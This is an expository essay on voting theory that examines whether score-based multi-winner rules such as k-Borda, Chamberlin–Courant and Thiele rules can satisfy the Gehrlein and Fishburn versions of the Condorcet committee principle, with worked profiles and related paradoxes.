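# The Condorcet committee principle in multi-winner elections, and whether score-based rules can satisfy it

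## How do pairwise majorities and point totals choose winners?

A multi-winner election fills several seats from a single list of candidates. Voters choose parliaments and boards of trustees this way, and hiring panels use it to draw up shortlists. Much of the theory grew out of two eighteenth-century ideas about how to pick one winner. Nicolas de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, wanted to compare candidates two at a time and let the majority settle each comparison. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda wanted to turn each ballot into points and add them up. The Condorcet committee principle extends the first idea to several seats. It requires a voting rule to elect a set of winners whenever majorities prefer that set to its rivals. Many of the best-known multi-winner rules add up points instead, which raises the question of whether they can satisfy the principle.

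### Ballots and committees

Suppose m candidates compete for k seats, with k smaller than m. A committee is a set of exactly k candidates, so four candidates and two seats give six possible committees. Fixing the size can rule out an outcome that every voter prefers. *Properties of multiwinner voting rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of voters who all rank a first, then b, then c, then d. With two seats to fill, every voter might prefer a alone to a and b together, but two candidates must be elected.

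A ranked ballot orders all the candidates from best to worst, without ties; "abcd" is short for a ballot with a first and d last. An approval ballot only separates the candidates a voter approves from the rest, and she may approve as many as she likes. Lackner and Skowron (2020), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, argue that approval ballots take much less effort to fill in. However, they don't record any order among the approved candidates. Neither ballot lets a voter express an opinion about combinations, such as that a and b would work well together while a and c would not. Anyone who wants to know which of two committees a voter prefers has to infer it from what she reports about individual candidates.

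A profile is the full list of the voters' ballots. A voting rule takes a profile and a number of seats and returns a winning committee, or several if they tie.

### Two candidates at a time

A candidate x is majority-preferred to a candidate y, or "beats" y, if more voters rank x above y than rank y above x. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate.

A Condorcet winner can have fewer first-place votes than other candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters: three rank the candidates ABCD, five ACBD, seven BDCA and six CBDA. Six voters rank C first, compared with eight for A and seven for B. Yet C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, so C is the Condorcet winner.

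Sometimes there is no such candidate. Take three voters with the ballots xyz, yzx and zxy. Two of the three rank x above y, two rank y above z, and two rank z above x, so the majorities form a cycle even though each voter ranks the candidates consistently. Condorcet published this in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* counts it among his two most prominent insights. Adding a second seat does not help, because the candidate left out still beats one of the two elected. Condorcet principles are therefore always conditional, and constrain a rule only when the majorities yield an answer.

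(Usage varies a little on ties. The encyclopedia's entry on social choice also counts a candidate who merely ties some contests as a Condorcet winner. Other authors call that a weak Condorcet winner and keep the plain name for a candidate who wins every contest outright.)

### Adding up points

A total score rule fixes in advance how many points each possible ballot gives to each possible committee. Write s(b, W) for the points that ballot b gives to committee W. With n voters casting ballots b1, ..., bn, the total of W is

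S(W) = s(b1, W) + s(b2, W) + ... + s(bn, W),

and the committee with the highest total wins. Nothing in this definition limits what the points may look like. The real restriction is that they add: what my ballot gives to W does not depend on how anybody else voted.

For ranked ballots, Elkind and colleagues single out a narrower family, the committee scoring rules. Here the points depend only on the positions that the members of W occupy on the ballot. Call these positions i1 < i2 < ... < ik, so that i1 is the position of the voter's favourite member of W. Better positions must never bring fewer points. Four rules in this family come up again and again:

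| Rule | Points that one ballot gives to W |
|---|---|
| Single non-transferable vote (SNTV) | 1 if i1 = 1, otherwise 0 |
| Bloc | the number of members of W in the top k positions |
| k-Borda | (m − i1) + (m − i2) + ... + (m − ik) |
| Chamberlin–Courant | m − i1 |

Under SNTV each voter in effect names one candidate, and under Bloc she names k. Under k-Borda a candidate earns a point from each voter for every candidate that voter ranks lower. These three rules score candidates separately and seat the k with the highest totals. Under Chamberlin–Courant, a voter scores a committee only by her favourite member, whom she would regard as her representative. A candidate's value to a committee therefore depends on who else is on it, so finding the winners requires comparing whole committees, which is computationally hard when there are many candidates and seats.

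With one seat, k-Borda is Borda's own rule, and it conflicts with Condorcet's for the 21 voters above. B gets 44 points and C gets 38, so B wins although C beats B head-to-head. In Borda's defense, B loses to C by a single vote and beats D by 21 to 0, and a method that counts only who won each contest ignores these margins. According to the encyclopedia's entry on voting methods, this debate is still open.

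### Twenty-two voters, two seats

A profile from Diss, Kamwa and Tlidi (2019), in *On some k-scoring rules for committee elections*, shows how far the four rules can drift apart. There are four candidates and two seats:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 4 | abcd |
| 4 | adcb |
| 4 | cbda |
| 4 | bcda |
| 6 | dbca |

Each entry in the table below is a pairwise count, the number of voters who rank the candidate on the left above the candidate at the top.

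| | a | b | c | d | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| b | 14 | – | 14 | 12 | 40 |
| c | 14 | 8 | – | 12 | 34 |
| d | 14 | 10 | 10 | – | 34 |

Candidate b beats everyone, c beats everyone except b, d beats only a, and a loses every contest by 14 to 8. (Diss and colleagues mistakenly label d, rather than a, as the candidate who loses to all others.) There is no cycle, and the majorities favor {b, c}, since each of its members beats both outsiders. Voting theorists call such a committee a Gehrlein committee.

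The points tell against it:

| Rule | Totals | Winning committee |
|---|---|---|
| SNTV | a 8, d 6, b 4, c 4 | {a, d} |
| Bloc | b 18, d 10, a 8, c 8 | {b, d} |
| k-Borda | b 40, c 34, d 34, a 24 | {b, c} and {b, d} tie |
| Chamberlin–Courant | {a, b} 56; {b, d} 54; {a, c}, {a, d} and {c, d} 50 each; {b, c} 48 | {a, b} |

SNTV elects a and d, the two candidates whom the majorities would leave out. It counts only first places, and a has the most of those despite coming last on the other 14 ballots. Bloc wrongly leaves out c, who is third on 14 ballots and last on none. A third place earns no points when k is 2, so d overtakes c.

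The tie under k-Borda is more instructive, I think one can fairly say, than an outright failure would be.

A candidate's Borda score equals the sum of its row in the pairwise table, because a candidate in position j on a ballot ranks above m − j others. Candidate c beats d by 12 to 10, which puts c two points ahead. But d gets 10 votes against b and c gets only 8, which cancels that lead. The second seat therefore depends on how c and d do against b, who wins a seat either way.

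Chamberlin–Courant ranks the majorities' committee, {b, c}, last of the six. Replacing c with a raises the total from 48 to 56. The four abcd voters get their first choice instead of their second, which adds 4 points, and the four adcb voters get their first choice instead of their third, which adds 8. Only the four cbda voters lose, by one point each. The committee {b, c} scores poorly because b and c please largely the same voters, and under this rule a second candidate who pleases the same voters adds almost nothing to the total.

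### Points from approval ballots

Approval ballots have their own family of total score rules, named after Thorvald Thiele, a Danish astronomer who proposed them in the 1890s. A Thiele rule has a list of weights w1, w2, w3 and so on. If a voter approves p members of W, her ballot gives W

w1 + w2 + ... + wp

points, and nothing if p is 0. With all weights equal to 1 the rule is approval counting, which seats the k candidates with the most approvals. Proportional approval voting uses the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., so that each further approved winner adds less. The weights 1, 0, 0, ... give the approval version of Chamberlin–Courant, where only the first approved winner counts.

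Lackner and Skowron illustrate these rules with an academic society whose 12 members elect a steering committee of four. Three members approve {a, b}, three approve {a, c}, two approve {a, d} and one approves {b, c, f}. Of the other three, one approves only e, one only f and one only g. Approval counting gives a tie between {a, b, c, d} and {a, b, c, f}. The approval version of Chamberlin–Courant elects {a, e, f, g}, the only committee that includes at least one candidate each member approves, though e and g have only one supporter each. Proportional approval voting elects {a, b, c, f}, with a total of 83/6.

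Definitions of Thiele rules differ slightly. Lackner and Skowron never let an extra approved winner lower a committee's points, whereas *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (2025) treats this only as the usual case. *Refined Characterizations of Approval-based Committee Scoring Rules* (2023) places Thiele rules in a larger class of rules that add points from approval ballots. In this class, the points may also depend on how many candidates the voter approved, which Thiele rules ignore. For example, a rule could give each candidate a quarter of a vote from a voter who approves four.

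### What counts as a majority when some voters are indifferent

A ranked ballot shows which of any two candidates the voter prefers, but many approval ballots do not, because a voter who approves both x and y, or neither, expresses no preference between them. The usual convention is to ignore such voters and say that a majority prefers x to y if more voters prefer x to y than y to x, however few express a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice expresses simple majority rule as a sum, with +1 for a vote for the first option, −1 for a vote for the second and 0 for an abstention. Only the sign of the sum matters, so abstentions do not affect the result.

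An absolute majority is stricter because it requires more than half of all voters, including the indifferent ones. In the academic society, five members approve a but not b, one approves b but not a, and six are indifferent. A majority therefore prefers a to b, by 5 to 1, but an absolute majority would require seven members. Candidate a also beats c (5 to 1) and d (6 to 0) without an absolute majority, so a is the Condorcet winner under the first meaning of "majority" but not the second.

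Llamazares (2005) notes that under simple majority an option can win with very little support if many people are indifferent, and that groups use absolute majorities when they want wide support. But requiring an absolute majority in effect counts every indifferent voter as an opponent. An option that beats another by an absolute majority also beats it by a simple majority, so the absolute version of the Condorcet principle constrains a rule in fewer elections and is easier to satisfy.

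Even when voters rank all the candidates without ties, they can still be indifferent between committees. For example, a voter who ranks a first and judges a committee only by her favourite member is indifferent between {a, c} and {a, d}, even if she prefers c to d.

### The question

It has long been known that with a single seat and ranked ballots, no rule that gives points for positions always elects the Condorcet winner. Elkind and colleagues conclude that any committee rule that becomes such a rule when k = 1 cannot satisfy any reasonable extension of Condorcet's criterion. Because this argument relies entirely on the one-seat case, it does not settle whether adding up points can ever guarantee the majority's committee when the number of seats is fixed at two or more, when voters cast approval ballots, or when the points follow some pattern other than positions on a ranking.

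## What does the principle require of a set of winners?

Condorcet's idea extends to several seats in two ways. One compares the set of winners with the individual candidates who were not elected, and the other compares it with the other committees that the voters could have elected.

A Gehrlein committee is a committee W whose members each beat every candidate outside W. With k seats and m candidates, the members of W must win all k(m − k) head-to-head contests against outsiders. Contests between two members or between two outsiders don't matter. In the earlier election with 22 voters, for example, {b, c} would still be a Gehrlein committee if c beat b.

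A committee W is a Fishburn committee if, for every other committee W′ of the same size, more voters prefer W to W′ than prefer W′ to W. Voters now compare entire committees, which usually far outnumber the candidates. With ten candidates and three seats, the members of a Gehrlein committee have to win a total of 21 contests against outsiders, while a Fishburn committee has to win 119 contests against other committees. With one seat, both definitions describe the Condorcet winner.

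The Condorcet committee principle requires a voting rule to elect such a committee whenever one exists, so it has a Gehrlein version and a Fishburn version. There can be only one Fishburn committee of a given size, since two would have to beat each other, and the same is true of Gehrlein committees. *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (Aziz, Elkind and colleagues, 2017) sets a strict standard for rules that return ties, requiring every winning committee to have the required property if any committee has it. By this standard the majority's committee must be the only winner, so k-Borda's tie between {b, c} and {b, d} violates the principle.

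### Fishburn, Gehrlein and an older dispute

Peter Fishburn published two papers in 1981, *Majority Committees* and *An Analysis of Simple Voting Systems for Electing Committees*. According to Darmann (2013), in *How hard is it to tell which is a Condorcet committee?*, Fishburn assumed that voters have preferences over committees, subject to certain conditions, and looked for a committee that a majority prefers to every other. Gehrlein (1985), in *The Condorcet criterion and committee selection*, cited Fishburn's work but compared individual members with individual non-members. Kamwa and Merlin (2018), in *Coincidence of Condorcet Committees*, suggest a practical motive for the change, which is that a voter may find it difficult to rank all the candidates when there are many, and much harder to rank all the committees.

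Kamwa and Merlin trace the two approaches to a dispute in the 1870s and 1880s between Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) and the Society for Proportional Representation. Following Coelho, they conclude from that dispute that an election that treats opinions about candidates separately from opinions about committees can produce a committee that a majority would rather replace with another.

Aziz and colleagues use the example of a panel filling two academic posts to show that a voter's opinions about candidates can differ from her opinions about committees. One panel member ranks the four applicants abcd for research and dcba for teaching. If she wants the new colleagues to complement each other, her favourite pair may well be {a, d}, although neither ranking puts both in the top two. Aziz and colleagues therefore consider Fishburn's approach natural for small working groups, and Gehrlein's for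 shortlists and prizes, where the people chosen need not work together. They then drop Fishburn's approach because voters who only rank candidates don't report such synergies.

The literature uses the name "Condorcet committee" for both ideas, which is a real nuisance. Kamwa (2017), in *On Stable Rules for Selecting Committees*, means Gehrlein's, Darmann means Fishburn's, and Aziz and colleagues avoid the term because several notions have a claim to it. (One of these is a set that beats each outsider jointly, in the sense that a majority prefers at least one of its members to that outsider.)

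### Good's set has no fixed size

A precursor to Gehrlein's definition is the Condorcet set, which the statistician I. J. Good defined in 1971 as the smallest set whose members all beat every candidate outside it. Such a set always exists, because the set of all candidates qualifies if nothing smaller does. But its size depends on the ballots, not on the number of seats.

Good's set can be too small or too large for the number of seats. For the 22 voters it is {b}, which leaves the second seat open. In an example from Kamwa, three voters cast the ballots acbd, bdca and dcba. Here b beats d, d beats c, c beats b, and all three beat a, so Good's set is {b, c, d}, which has one member too many for two seats. With three seats, {b, c, d} is also the Gehrlein committee. There is no Gehrlein committee with two seats, because any two of b, c and d leave out a candidate who beats one of them.

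### Committees of different sizes are nested

If S and T are both Gehrlein committees for the same ballots, and T is at least as large as S, then T contains S.

If some member x of S were missing from T, then T would have some member y who is not in S, because T has at least as many members as S. Then x beats y, because x is in S and y is not. But y also beats x, because y is in T and x is not. Both cannot be true, so every member of S is in T.

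If S and T have the same size, the argument shows that they are identical, so there is at most one Gehrlein committee for each number of seats, a fact Kamwa credits to Good and to Miller. If T is larger, it contains S, so adding seats never removes anyone. For example, whenever Gehrlein committees exist for both two and five seats, the committee of five includes the pair. Good's set is the smallest of these nested committees. The argument doesn't carry over to Fishburn committees without further assumptions, because a voter's preferences among pairs may be unrelated to her preferences among groups of five.

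Aziz and colleagues show how to find the whole chain. They draw an arrow from x to y whenever x beats or ties with y, and put two candidates in the same block if arrows lead from each to the other, either directly or through other candidates.

- The blocks form a ranking, in which every member of a higher block beats every member of a lower one. If there were a tie or a win in the wrong direction, the arrows would lead back up and the two blocks would be one.
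- A Gehrlein committee can't split a block. If it did, arrows would lead from some outsider to some member, and somewhere along that path an outsider would beat or tie with a member.

A Gehrlein committee must therefore consist of the top block, or the top two blocks, and so on. A Gehrlein committee of size k exists exactly when one or more blocks, taken in order from the top, contain k candidates in total.

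If three voters cast the ballots abcde, acdbe and adbce, all of them rank a first and e last, but b beats c, c beats d and d beats b. The blocks are {a}, {b, c, d} and {e}. The Gehrlein committee for one seat is {a}, and for four seats it is {a, b, c, d}. For two or three seats there is none, because the cut-off between winners and losers would split the cycle, and some winner would lose to an excluded candidate. A cycle wholly among the winners or wholly among the losers does not rule out a Gehrlein committee.

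### Allowing ties

In a weak Gehrlein committee, every member beats or ties every outsider in a head-to-head contest. Later authors disagree on whether Gehrlein's definition was the weak one. Kamwa and Merlin attribute to him the version in which members must beat every outsider, whereas Aziz and colleagues describe his definition as an extension of the weak Condorcet winner. The two versions are equivalent when the number of voters is odd and no ballot contains ties, because no contest can then end in a tie.

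Where ties do occur, there may be several weak Gehrlein committees of the same size, and they need not be nested. Kamwa gives a profile with six voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | adbc |
| 1 | bcda |
| 1 | cabd |
| 1 | bacd |

Candidate a beats everyone and b beats c, but d ties with both b and c. The weak Gehrlein committees are {a, b} and {a, d} for two seats, and {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} for three. {a, d} is not a subset of {a, b, c}. The nesting proof fails here because b and d tie, so neither has to beat the other. Under the strict definition, no committee of two or three qualifies.

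If two voters cast the ballots abc and cba, every pair of candidates ties, so every committee is a weak Gehrlein committee and none is a strict one.

The weak definition, which Kamwa calls less demanding, is easier for a committee to meet but harder for a voting rule to satisfy. Suppose W is a strict Gehrlein committee and W′ is a different committee of the same size. Some member of W who is not in W′ beats some member of W′ who is not in W, so W′ is not even weakly Gehrlein. A strict Gehrlein committee is therefore the only weak one of its size. A rule that always elects a weak Gehrlein committee when one exists must then elect the strict one when there is one, and must also elect a weak one when there is no strict one but a weak one exists. Papers on "stable" rules often mean this harder requirement, as Kamwa's does.

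Ties also make the search much harder. Aziz and colleagues give a fast method for the strict version, which only requires adding up the sizes of the top blocks. They prove that the weak version is NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast in all cases as the number of candidates grows. Tied candidates can be included or left out in many combinations, and finding a combination of exactly the right size resembles filling a knapsack exactly with items of different sizes.

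### When does a Gehrlein committee exist?

In the simplest case, the majority relation has no ties or cycles, so it ranks all the candidates, and the top k form a Gehrlein committee for every k. For example, the majorities among the 22 voters rank the candidates b, c, d, a, so the chain of committees is {b}, {b, c}, {b, c, d}.

Such a ranking always exists if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed along a line, say from left to right in politics, so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from her favourite on either side. Under these two conditions there are no majority cycles or ties, so a Gehrlein committee exists for every number of seats. With an even number of voters, ties can occur. For example, the ballots abc and cba are single-peaked with b in the middle, but every pair of candidates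 ties.

*Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) shows that when preferences are single-peaked, the members of a Gehrlein committee occupy neighbouring places on the line. Suppose x and y were both members and an outsider z stood between them. Every voter who prefers x to z has her favourite on x's side of z, and every voter who prefers y to z has hers on y's side. The principle requires both groups to be majorities, which is impossible because no voter is in both.

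Another sufficient condition is that preferences are single-crossing, meaning that the voters can be lined up so that the relative order of any two candidates changes at most once along the line. With an odd number of voters, the majority ranking is then the middle voter's ballot, so the Gehrlein committee consists of that voter's top k candidates. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, three voters rank the candidates abc and four rank them cba. The middle voter, the fourth in line, ranks c first and b second, so with two seats the committee is {b, c}.

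Without any such structure, existence becomes much less likely as the number of candidates grows. Kamwa reports the results of Gehrlein's simulations:

| Candidates | Seats | Chance that a Gehrlein committee exists |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 73.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 82.4% |
| 7 | 3 | 35% |
| 7 | 4 | 31.2% |

Kamwa concludes that the chance of a Gehrlein committee existing tends to fall as the number of candidates or seats rises. The figures for four candidates contradict the claim about seats, because a cycle of three candidates can fit inside a committee of three, but with two seats it must include both winners and losers. If every voter reverses their ranking, the candidates outside a Gehrlein committee become a Gehrlein committee. A simulation in which all rankings are equally likely should therefore give the same chance for three seats out of seven as for four. If Gehrlein's simulation was of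 this kind, the gap between 35% and 31.2% is probably sampling error.

A Fishburn committee may also fail to exist. Take the ballots xyz, yzx and zxy with two seats, and suppose that when two committees differ in one candidate, each voter prefers the one with the candidate she ranks higher. Then the committees form a cycle, as the candidates do: {x, y} beats {x, z} because y beats z, {x, z} beats {y, z} because x beats y, and {y, z} beats {x, y} because z beats x.

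### What the principle leaves open

Brams and Fishburn (2002) note in *Voting Procedures* that Condorcet was unclear about how to proceed when no candidate beats all the others. The committee principle likewise leaves open whom to elect when no Gehrlein or Fishburn committee exists.

When no Gehrlein committee exists, the Gehrlein version of the principle doesn't restrict which committee a rule elects. This happens with two seats and the ballots abcde, acdbe and adbce. A rule could elect {b, e}, leaving out a, whom all three voters rank first, and seating e, whom they all rank last, without violating the principle. Ruling this out requires a further condition. Kamwa, for instance, separately checks whether a rule always seats the Condorcet winner when there is one. Any weak Gehrlein committee must include the Condorcet winner, since otherwise an outsider would beat its members, so this check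 adds a requirement only when no weak Gehrlein committee exists.

The principle also differs from a much stronger demand, that a rule agree with the majority about every pair of committees. For a total score rule, the principle says that if W* is the majority's committee, then

S(W*) > S(W) for every other committee W.

Full agreement would mean that, for any two committees W and W′, S(W) > S(W′) exactly when a majority prefers W to W′. No total score rule can achieve this for all profiles. The cycle of x, y and z would require S({x, y}) > S({x, z}) > S({y, z}) > S({x, y}), which is impossible. The same problem affects any method that ranks all the committees from best to worst, whether or not it adds up points. The principle avoids it by requiring nothing when the committees form a cycle.

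Even without a cycle, a rule can disagree with a majority and still satisfy the principle in that election. Suppose three voters rank the candidates abcd and two rank them adbc. Candidates a and b both beat c and d, so {a, b} is the Gehrlein committee for two seats. Under k-Borda, a gets 15 points, b gets 8, d gets 4 and c gets 3, so {a, b} wins with 23. But c beats d by 3 to 2, so three of the five voters would presumably prefer {a, c} to {a, d}, and k-Borda ranks these committees the other way, with 18 points for {a, c} and 19 for {a, d}. This does not violate the principle, because neither committee is the majority's choice overall.

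To prove that a rule violates the principle, one therefore has to find a profile in which some committee meets the full definition, Gehrlein's or Fishburn's, and another committee scores at least as many points. Finding two committees that the rule and the majority rank in opposite orders is not enough.

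## How do majorities over candidates relate to majorities over whole committees?

Ranked ballots determine the result of every contest between two candidates, but they only partly determine voters' preferences between committees. Theorists therefore use a preference extension, a rule that derives a voter's preferences between committees from her preferences between candidates. Whether a Fishburn committee exists can depend on which extension they choose.

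### From candidates to committees

Four extensions for ranked ballots will be useful here.

- Under Borda totals, a voter adds up the Borda points that her ballot gives to the members, and prefers the committee with the higher sum.
- Under the best-member extension, she compares only her favourite member of each committee.
- Under leximax, she also compares the favourites first, but if they are the same person she moves on to the second-best members, and so on down.
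- Under leximin, she starts with the worst members and works upwards.

With approval ballots, a voter usually prefers whichever committee has more members she approves.

For the ballot abcd and two seats, Borda totals, leximax and leximin all rank {a, b} first, {a, c} second, {b, d} fifth and {c, d} last. They differ only on {a, d} and {b, c}. Leximax ranks {a, d} higher because it contains a, leximin ranks {b, c} higher because it excludes d, and under Borda totals the two tie with 3 points each.

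These three extensions agree so often because they are all responsive, meaning that replacing one member with a candidate the voter likes better always gives her a committee she prefers. The best-member extension is not responsive, because it compares committees only by the voter's favourite member of each.

Kaymak and Sanver (2003), in *Sets of alternatives as Condorcet winners*, identify exactly which comparisons between committees follow from responsiveness alone. Suppose a voter ranks the members of each of two committees, X and Y, from best to worst. X dominates Y for this voter if X's best member is at least as good as Y's best, X's second-best is at least as good as Y's second-best, and so on. In that case every responsive extension ranks X higher, because Y can be turned into X through a series of single replacements that are all improvements. If X does not dominate Y, some responsive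 extension ranks Y higher, because for some j, Y's jth-best member is better than X's jth-best. A voter who cares mainly about how many members are at least as good as Y's jth-best will prefer Y, which has at least j such members, while X has fewer.

In the earlier election with 22 voters, {b, c} was the Gehrlein committee and SNTV elected {a, d}. The ballots don't determine which of the two a majority prefers:

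| Extension | Prefer {b, c} | Prefer {a, d} | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda totals | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Leximin | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Leximax | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| Best member | 8 | 14 | 0 |

### Every Fishburn committee is a Gehrlein committee

If preferences are responsive, the two readings of the principle are connected in one direction.

Let W be a Fishburn committee, and let W′ be the committee formed by replacing a member x with an outsider y. Since W and W′ differ only in x and y, a voter prefers W to W′ exactly when she prefers x to y. A majority prefers W to W′ because W is a Fishburn committee, so a majority prefers x to y. This holds for every member and every outsider, so W is a Gehrlein committee.

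Kamwa and Merlin prove this for leximax and leximin, including when some voters use one and some use the other. They also prove it for separable preferences, where a voter's choice between x and y doesn't depend on who else is on the committee.

The proof uses only rivals that differ from W by one member. Sekar, Sikdar and Xia (2017), in *Condorcet Consistent Bundling with Social Choice*, show that a committee is a Gehrlein committee exactly when it beats every such rival. A Fishburn committee must also beat all the other committees, another 98 in the earlier example with ten candidates and three seats. With a single seat, or with one seat fewer than there are candidates, any two committees differ by just one member, so the two readings are equivalent. They can differ only when there are at least four candidates and at least two seats.

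The Gehrlein version of the principle is therefore the stronger requirement on voting rules. If preferences are responsive, a rule that always elects the Gehrlein committee when there is one will also elect the Fishburn committee when there is one. But a rule that does not elect a Gehrlein committee violates the Fishburn version only if that committee also beats all committees that differ from it by more than one member.

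With these 22 voters, {b, c} is the only committee that could be a Fishburn committee under a responsive extension. It is a Fishburn committee if voters compare committees by Borda totals or by leximin. Under leximax, it loses to {a, d}, so no Fishburn committee exists.

Without responsiveness, majorities over committees may not reflect majorities over candidates. If the 22 voters judge a committee only by their favourite member, {a, b} beats every other pair, with its narrowest win being 12 to 10 against {c, d}. This makes {a, b} the Fishburn committee, although a loses to every other candidate. The pair wins because eight voters rank a first and most of the others are content as long as b is elected. Chamberlin–Courant also elects {a, b}.

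Kamwa and Merlin reach a similar result with voters who value diversity and most prefer the pair made up of their first and last choices. If five such voters rank the candidates abdc, bdca, cbda, cdba and dabc, the Gehrlein committee is {b, d}. The Fishburn committee is {a, c}, which shares no member with it, because three of the five voters have a and c at opposite ends of their ballots and so like that pair best. This preference is odd if the ballot records a voter's overall opinion of each candidate, since her favourite pair then includes the person she likes least. It makes more sense in cases like the two academic posts, where a ranking may record only one quality.

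### Winning every contest and losing the election

Responsive preferences don't guarantee the converse. A committee can win all its contests between candidates and still lose to another committee. Consider seven voters, four candidates and two seats:

| Voters | Ballot | Borda points for {a, b} | Borda points for {c, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | abcd | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | cadb | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | cbda | 2 | 4 |
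| 1 | dacb | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | dbca | 2 | 4 |

Candidates a and b each beat c and d by 4 to 3, so {a, b} is the Gehrlein committee. For example, the three abcd voters and the dacb voter prefer a to c. But the last four voters, a majority, all prefer {c, d} to {a, b}.

Every responsive extension gives the same 4 to 3 result, not just Borda totals. Each of the last four voters ranks one of c and d first and the other third, with a and b in second and fourth, so {c, d} dominates {a, b} for all of them. Only {a, b} could have been a Fishburn committee, so there is none. The committees form a cycle: {a, b} beats {a, c} because b beats c, {a, c} beats {c, d} because a beats d, and {c, d} beats {a, b}.

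This happens because three voters, those with the ranking abcd, hold most of the support for a and b. Each of the seven voters has a preference in each of the four contests between a member of {a, b} and an outsider, which makes 28 preferences. Sixteen of these favor a or b, with twelve coming from the abcd voters and one from each of the other four voters. Contests between candidates count each preference separately, so the abcd voters' support helps a or b in every contest. In a contest between whole committees, each of these voters has only one vote, however strongly she favors {a, b}.

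The same count shows that an example of this kind needs at least seven voters. With an odd number n of voters, candidates a and b need (n + 1)/2 votes in each of the four contests, or 2n + 2 in total. If {c, d} dominates {a, b} for (n + 1)/2 voters, those voters supply at most one vote each, and the remaining (n − 1)/2 voters supply at most four each. These votes can reach 2n + 2 only if n is at least 7. With an even number of voters, the minimum is higher.

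Kamwa and Merlin use an almost identical profile, in which the first three voters rank the candidates abcd, abdc and bacd instead of all ranking them abcd. This changes the k-Borda committee from {a, c} to {a, b}. With three identical abcd ballots, a gets 13 points, c 11, b 10 and d 8. In Kamwa and Merlin's version, a gets 12, b 11, c 10 and d 9.

The second outcome violates the Gehrlein version of the principle but not the Fishburn version, because no Fishburn committee exists. {a, c} also loses to {a, b} by 4 to 3, so it is hardly a compromise between the two versions. In the first case, k-Borda elects the committee that the Gehrlein version requires, but four of the seven voters prefer {c, d} to that committee.

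### Majorities on the parts and on the package

The same conflict arises when voters decide several yes-or-no questions. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three questions. Two voters want a yes to all three. The other three each want a yes to a different question and a no to the other two. Every question passes by 3 to 2, but three of the five voters disagree with two of the three decisions, so they would have preferred the opposite result on all three. This is known as Anscombe's paradox.

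The arithmetic resembles that of the seven voters. Nine of the fifteen opinions are in favor, and the two enthusiasts hold six of them.

Ostrogorski's paradox is more general. As Baharav and colleagues define it, the paradox occurs when the package of majority decisions loses to some other package, which need not be its exact opposite. Political scientists often describe it in terms of parties or candidates with platforms. In Kelly's *The Ostrogorski Paradox* (1989), two candidates take opposite positions on three issues, and each voter supports the one she agrees with on more issues. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) reports two terms from Bezembinder and van Acker. The "direct outcome" comes from taking a majority on each issue, and the "representative outcome" comes from letting each voter choose a party and then counting each party's voters. Gehrlein's definition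 resembles the first procedure, and Fishburn's resembles the second.

Kadane (1972) proved a counterpart to the one-way implication in *On Division of the Question*. If voters judge the issues separately and one platform beats all others, that platform must take the majority position on every issue. Baharav and colleagues give a short proof that again uses a single replacement. If a platform goes against the majority on some issue, reversing that decision gives a platform that beats it.

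Kadane applied this to American state constitutions. Between 1967 and 1969, voters in five states rejected a revision offered as a single package. Four other states divided their revisions into 37 parts, and voters approved 35. Kadane argued that most voters favored reform in general, but each proposal had a few vehement opponents, who together could defeat a package. Nine states are too few to rule out other explanations, such as the divided revisions being more popular to begin with.

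Even when a majority supports each member of a committee, every voter can prefer a different committee. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, describe three voters who elect a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief, with two candidates for each office. Each voter is in the minority for a different office, the one she cares about most. Each winner gets two of the three votes, but all three voters would prefer the three losers.

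A Gehrlein committee can also lose to another committee under leximax. Suppose three voters cast the ballots dabcef, eabcdf and fabcde to fill three seats. Candidates a, b and c each beat d, e and f by 2 to 1. But {d, e, f} contains every voter's first choice, so under leximax all three voters prefer it to {a, b, c}.

Baharav and colleagues cite and extend Wagner's rule that, for yes-or-no questions, Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the majorities average at least three quarters. There is no such guarantee when voters compare committees by leximax, even if the majorities between candidates are larger. Suppose there are five seats, five voters and ten candidates, and each voter ranks a different outsider first, then the five members of the Gehrlein committee, then the other outsiders. Every member beats every outsider by 4 to 1, yet all five voters prefer the committee of outsiders. This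 result is due to leximax at least as much as to Gehrlein committees, because leximax assumes that a voter would accept any number of poor colleagues to get her favourite elected. If voters compare committees by Borda totals instead, all five prefer the Gehrlein committee.

### When the two readings coincide

Kaymak and Sanver ask what the ballots alone can establish if all one knows about voters' preferences over committees is that they are responsive. With an odd number of voters, they give two tests:

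- W is a Fishburn committee under every combination of responsive preferences if and only if, for each rival, W dominates that rival in the eyes of more than half the voters.
- W is a Fishburn committee under at least one such combination if and only if no rival dominates W in the eyes of more than half the voters.

Any committee that more than half the voters rank as their top k passes the first test. Other committees can also pass, because a different majority may favor the committee over each rival. For example, if three voters cast the ballots abcd, acbd and bdac, {a, b} passes even though only the first voter ranks a and b in the top two places. The Gehrlein committee in the seven-voter example fails even the second test, because {c, d} dominates it for four of the voters.

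The second test is easier to pass than it may look, because each voter can have a different extension, chosen to suit the committee being tested. Kamwa and Merlin object to this freedom and ask what happens when all voters use the same extension in every election. In their example, three voters have the ballots abcd, dabc and cabd. No pair dominates the Gehrlein committee {a, b} for a majority, so it passes Kaymak and Sanver's second test. But if all three voters use leximax, {c, d} beats {a, b} by 2 to 1. If they all use leximin instead, {a, b} beats {c, d} unanimously and is the Fishburn committee.

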